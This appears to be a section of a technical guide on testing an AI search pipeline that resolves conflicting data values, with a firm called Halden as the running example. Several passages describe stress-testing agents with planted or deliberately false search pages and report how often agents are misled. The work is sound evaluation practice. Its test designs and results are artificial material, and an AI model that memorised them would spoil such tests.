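Replacing human reviewers with a second model doesn't remove the problem. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI-written financial briefs that contained planted errors. It caught about a third of the errors when it could look up only one line of the company's accounts. Human and model reviewers both need enough time and access to check the source.

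### Staged release and a tested way back

The owner should release approved values in stages, for example by starting with 50 rows or changing the setting on one server, and check the results before continuing. If 10% of the values are wrong, a batch of 50 almost certainly contains at least one error. If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance is about 5%. Checking a small first batch can therefore reveal widespread errors, such as those from a broken prompt or a bad model update, but will usually miss rare ones.

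Someone also has to examine the batch, because a wrong city or a missing certificate check doesn't cause complaints. To check the certificate setting, they run the tests with deliberately bad certificates on the first server before changing the second. In the meantime, some users have the old table and others have the new one, so two reports may disagree for a day.

The last safeguard is a way to restore the previous state. L3M keeps a journal of the agents' edits, from which it can restore a file's exact contents. Its developers have proved this property for their code, assuming that the storage system returns what it saved. But the journal can't take back a web request or a file that has already left the computer. A pipeline should therefore postpone irreversible actions, such as publishing the table or emailing a customer, until the earlier stages have succeeded. Eisenach and colleagues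 save reviewers' time by letting agents make reversible changes freely and asking a person only about certain irreversible ones.

An untested backup may turn out to be incomplete when the owner needs it. The owner should rehearse on a copy of the system by putting York into Halden's row, letting the later programs run, restoring Leeds everywhere, and then running the nightly job once more to make sure that York doesn't come back. Timing the rehearsal gives a better estimate of $L$. If a tested restore procedure cuts the cost of a wrong city from $200 to $100, the acceptable chance of error doubles to 5%, and fewer cases have to go to a person.

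## Testing the pipeline

A rehearsed restore limits the damage from a wrong value, but the owner also needs to know how often the pipeline writes one. Published results can't show that rate for a particular pipeline, so the owner has to test the whole pipeline on conflicts with known answers, first with ordinary evidence and then with deliberately corrupted evidence.

### Collecting past conflicts

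The best test cases come from the pipeline's own log. The owner should draw them at random from all past conflicts, because the ones reviewers have already settled are mostly hard. The owner should also keep cases that are difficult to check. Steiner and Bizer's students chose entities whose values they could verify reliably from outside sources, and a test built that way would leave out many firms like Halden.

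A random sample may contain few of the cases most likely to go wrong, so the owner should add obscure firms and firms that have moved since the as-of date, and report the results for each group separately. Each case needs the column definition, the as-of date, the correct value and a saved copy of the evidence. If a person can't find the answer in any public source, the case stays in the test with "unknown" as the correct result.

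Answers about the present go out of date. *TimeWarp* (2026), a study of how agents cope with changing websites, warns that the data behind a live test can change and make its answer key unreliable. A fixed as-of date avoids this. If a question asks where Halden was at the end of 2022, the answer will always be Leeds, though the pages that show it may disappear.

### Comparing rules, memory and search

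The owner should run the same cases through the fixed rules, the model without search, and the model with search. Without the second run, nobody can tell whether a right answer came from the web or from the model's memory. When Rousseau and colleagues took away the search tool, GPT-5-mini at high reasoning effort still correctly answered 68.5% of their questions from HotpotQA, a set based on Wikipedia, but only 2% of those from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the harder BrowseComp set. A pipeline tested only on famous firms could therefore score well even if its search tool were useless.

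The log also has to record whether the agent searched. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long engineering tasks, few runs used the search tool when it was available. Comparing runs with and without access to the tool therefore measured the effect of offering search, which can be much smaller than the effect of using it.

### How many cases to test

A small test cannot rule out a low error rate, even if the pipeline gets every case right. By the formula used to set the review threshold, a pipeline that makes no errors on 300 independent cases could still have an error rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. That would mean up to 40 wrong values among 4,000 searched conflicts. For other test sizes, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

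Comparing two versions takes many more cases. To detect a true difference as large as the one between Steiner and Bizer's averages, 77.3% with web search and 81.6% with the students' values, a test needs this many values for each version:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.773 \times 0.227 + 0.816 \times 0.184\,]}{(0.816-0.773)^2} \approx 1{,}400$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Detecting larger differences takes far fewer cases, and about 120 per version would be enough to tell 70% from 85%. Steiner and Bizer's test sets had 15 to 23 entities each.

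The formula assumes that each version runs on different cases. If both run on the same cases, only those that exactly one version gets right affect the comparison. If these make up 10% of the total, about 420 cases would be enough to detect the 4.3-point difference.

Three cells about one firm also provide less information than three cells about different firms, because an agent that confuses Halden with another firm may get its city, website and founders all wrong.

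### A planted page in a closed test

Next, the owner adds a planted page to saved search results, as SAFESEARCH did. For Halden, the owner could write that the firm has been in York since 2021. The page should stay in a private test file, because other people could cite it if it were on the open web, as happened when researchers published the invented disease bixonimania.

The planted page also mustn't stand out, or a model could learn to spot it without judging the evidence. When Zhao and colleagues inserted documents into real search results, they matched each one to the style of the documents around it, put it in a random position, and kept the amount of inserted material the same across all types of test case.

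### The DeepStress method

A planted page tests one false claim at a time. DeepStress, which Rousseau and colleagues released in July 2026, varies the quality of all the evidence an agent receives. It replaces the search tool with a simulator. Each time the agent sends a query, a language model writes one page of about 100 words, with a title and an address. The tester controls three properties of these pages separately:

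- **Trustworthiness** is whether the page looks credible. An untrustworthy page has an address from a list of fake or misleading websites and a clickbait style, but its facts can still be right.
- **Relevance** is whether the page addresses the query. An irrelevant page is about a different question from the same dataset.
- **Factuality** is whether the claims are correct. The simulator bases accurate pages on documents known to support the right answer, and puts severe errors into false ones.

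The tester sets the probability of each property, and the simulator draws each page's properties at random. In one condition, all the pages were good. In the other six, one property was bad in either half or all of the pages while the other two stayed good. Twelve systems answered 200 questions from each of the two datasets under all seven conditions, for 33,600 runs in total. Six of the systems were GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, each at three levels of reasoning effort, and the other six used small open models. An agent could search up to 100 times per question.

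The table averages the results of the twelve systems. The last column counts runs that reached the search limit or ended without an answer in the required format.

| Pages returned | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All good | 65.8% | 19.3% | 3.5% | 11.5% |
| Half look untrustworthy | 64.7% | 19.2% | 3.5% | 12.6% |
| All look untrustworthy | 56.8% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 18.7% |
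| Half irrelevant | 58.3% | 23.1% | 5.4% | 13.2% |
| All irrelevant | 17.7% | 36.8% | 16.8% | 28.7% |
| Half false | 47.5% | 31.0% | 7.0% | 14.5% |
| All false | 17.1% | 49.4% | 15.4% | 18.2% |

The appearance of the pages had the smallest effect. Search-R1 answered correctly 78% to 80% of the time, no matter how disreputable the pages looked. GPT-5-mini at high effort searched more when the pages looked more disreputable, and the share of its runs that reached the search limit rose from 32% to 63%.

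False pages caused more wrong answers than irrelevant ones, though the share of correct answers was almost the same. An agent can notice that a page is off topic, but a false page on the right subject looks like an answer. When every page was false, Search-R1 gave a wrong answer 89.5% of the time. GPT-5-mini at high effort did so only 8.2% of the time, but 63.5% of its runs reached the search limit.

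Most of the correct answers the systems gave despite bad evidence came from memory. With only false pages, the systems averaged 34% accuracy on HotpotQA and 0.3% on BrowseComp-Plus. An owner should expect accuracy closer to 0.3% for a firm as obscure as Halden.

The invented pages limit how far these results apply. Some contained glaring errors, such as one that described the French composer Debussy as a 17th-century inventor of fugues. A page that puts Halden in the wrong city is far more plausible. The false pages also didn't have to agree with one another, so an agent that found both true and false pages could find the truth by searching several times and looking for what stayed the same. Someone trying to mislead the agent would make the false pages match.

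Three people checked 50 generated pages, and in 13 of 69 judgments on pages meant to be accurate, they found the content false. A pipeline owner can reduce this problem by starting with real pages and changing only the city or the date. The systems tested are also fairly weak by current standards, so the method will stay useful longer than the scores.

### What the DeepStress score rewards

Rousseau and colleagues wanted a score that gives an agent credit for declining to answer when the evidence is bad. They define the reliability of the evidence, $\rho$, as the share of trustworthy pages times the share of relevant pages times the share of accurate ones. If half the pages are false and everything else is good, $\rho$ is 0.5. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and an abstention scores $1-\rho$. For a system that is correct in a share $c$ of cases and abstains in a share $a$,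 the average is

$$c + (1-\rho)\,a$$

If an abstention earns a credit of $\rho = 0.5$, an agent that answers correctly 40% of the time, abstains 30% and is wrong 30% scores $0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.55$. An agent that is correct 50% of the time and wrong 50% scores 0.50. Plain accuracy would rank the second agent higher, although it makes many more errors.

For a pipeline, the score still penalizes guessing too little. At $\rho = 0.5$, an agent gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. With perfect evidence, abstaining earns no points, so even a wild guess can't lower the agent's score. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) instead uses a score that subtracts points for wrong answers. A pipeline's owner can set the penalty from the costs of errors and reviews. If a review costs $5 and a wrong city costs $200, as before, the owner can give 1 point for a correct value, 0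 for an abstention and −39 for an error. Answering is then worthwhile only when the agent is more than 97.5% likely to be right. Under this score the two agents average −11.3 and −19, so the owner would do better to send every case to a person.

The DeepStress score also gives the same credit for reaching the search limit as for abstaining. This helped GPT-5-mini at high effort score 0.96 under the worst conditions, the highest of any system, although most of its runs ran out of searches. Rousseau and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable.

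Because $\rho$ includes appearance, it is zero when every page is accurate but looks untrustworthy, and an agent that refuses to answer gets full marks. Yet a small local archive with an ugly website may be the best evidence of where Halden was in 2022. The score also gives full credit for a correct answer from memory when every page is false, which would leave the pipeline with a value that has no supporting source.

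### Removing the correct page

To test abstention, the owner runs a case once with all the pages and once without any page that supports the correct answer. In the Halden case, the scaffold would remove the register filing, the newspaper story and any other page that mentions Leeds. Only undated pages about York would remain, and the agent should leave the conflict unresolved.

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, did this with 557 questions and 21 million Wikipedia passages. For each question, they deleted the articles that supported the answer and any other passage that contained it. The search tool still returned other passages, so a failed search looked like a successful one. They also tested adding an instruction to the prompt and, separately, having the tool report that it had found nothing reliable. The table shows how often agents abstained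 when the answer was missing, averaged over the two question sets.

| Agent | Ordinary results | Prompt says to answer "unknown" without evidence | Tool reports that it found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% |

The strongest models abstained least. Opus 5.5 was right from memory in about 41% of these cases and wrong in about half. The true error rate may be somewhat lower, because the software graded answers by matching text and sometimes missed correct ones. Models have less to recall about a small firm, but they can still guess from the conflicting values in the prompt.

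The tool's report that the answer was missing was very effective with the Qwen models, but this experiment used a perfect detector of missing answers. A simple detector based on search scores triggered the report for Qwen3-8B in only 16% to 37% of the cases without an answer. A pipeline owner can measure the benefit of a perfect detector in a test, but shouldn't expect the same benefit in actual use.

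If the agent still answers "Leeds" after the scaffold removes all the evidence, the test should count that as a failure. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* applies the same rule to questions whose answers are missing from a private store, and penalises even correct answers because the store can't have supplied them. The owner should also repeat the test with live search. Xie and colleagues found that live web search gave the most accurate answers of the four sources they compared, but made models worse at recognising unanswerable questions.

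### Changing the order of the pages

Page order matters little when only one page contains an answer. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al., 2026) gave models 20 documents and moved the only useful one between five positions. In English, accuracy varied by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and by 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model.

Conflicting pages are a harder test. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) used 920 biomedical questions and reversed the order of two documents that disagreed. This changed 11.4% to 25.2% of the answers, depending on the model. All six models were more accurate when the correct document came first. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) also found that earlier evidence carried more weight, but Carletti and colleagues found that later evidence did. An owner therefore can't fix the problem by always putting the register first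 or last.

Running each case in both orders takes little extra work when the pages are already on disk. If Halden's city changes with the order, the agent hasn't settled the conflict, and the case should go to a person.

Some answers change between identical runs, so the test also needs repeats in the same order. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning and Li, 2026) tested a system on 400 questions with a small index and then with one seven times as large, collecting two answers per question each time. Answers from different indexes disagreed in meaning 21.1% of the time, but answers from the same index disagreed 10.9% of the time, so only the difference, about 10 points, was due to the larger index. Accuracy fell by just 1.5 points because the gains and losses mostly cancelled out, so an average can hide many changed rows.

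### Checking the graders

Code can grade a city or a date by comparing it with the known answer. Judging whether a page supports that answer usually takes a language model, and model graders make mistakes. While building their benchmark, Zhao and colleagues had experts read 1,718 test cases that had passed a first check by a leading model. The experts removed 332 because they disagreed with the models' verdicts.

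A grader can also favour a score because of its place in a list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found this bias in most of the models it tested, though the favoured position varied by model. Shuffling the list removes the bias, but it brought the grades closer to people's only when the grader had been strongly biased. The owner should have a person grade a random sample of the same answers, compare those grades with the model's, and repeat the check whenever the grading model changes.

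### A web that changes between runs

Live search results change, so a test can give a different result next week even if the pipeline hasn't changed. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), which used the commercial search service Tavily, recommends running all the versions being compared within a short period and saving the raw search responses. Alternating the versions case by case is safer still, because a change in the service then affects them all about equally.

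Saving search responses makes a test repeatable. *SciHazard* (2026) stores every search response under a code calculated from the query, the settings and the date limit. Later runs use the stored response and go to the live web only if there isn't one. This works well for a fixed list of queries, but an agent may word its query differently each time and miss the stored response. To keep an agent's test off the live web, the owner needs a saved collection of pages that the agent can search freely.

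Later information can also leak into tests about the past. *OWE-Bench* checked for this with 150 forecasting questions whose outcomes were known. When a model could see only saved copies of the web from before each question's cutoff, its forecasts were about as accurate as betting market prices at the time. When pages were filtered only by publication date, the model beat the market, which suggests that some pages revealed the outcome. However, the saved copies didn't recreate the search ranking of the time and slightly favoured items that became prominent later.

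Grading should also use saved pages. Liu and colleagues' grader revisits the pages an agent cited, so the same answer could pass one week and fail the next if those pages change.

### Sampling after release

The tests before release can't cover every future page, so the owner should keep checking a random sample of the values that search decided.

Suppose the normal error rate is 1% and a person checks 50 values a week. A single error doesn't warrant investigation, since about 40% of ordinary weeks will have at least one. Three or more errors would occur in only about 1.4% of ordinary weeks, but in 46% of weeks if the rate rose to 5%. An owner who investigates whenever a week has three or more errors would, on average, have less than one false alarm a year and notice the rise after about two weeks. A pipeline that settles thousands of conflicts a night could write many wrong values in that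 time, so it needs daily samples.

The saved test cases help to find the cause when the pipeline's performance drops. If it does worse on the saved pages than it did before release, the model or the scaffold has probably changed. If it does as well as before on the saved pages but worse on new conflicts, the owner should look at the search service, the web pages and the kinds of conflict now coming in.
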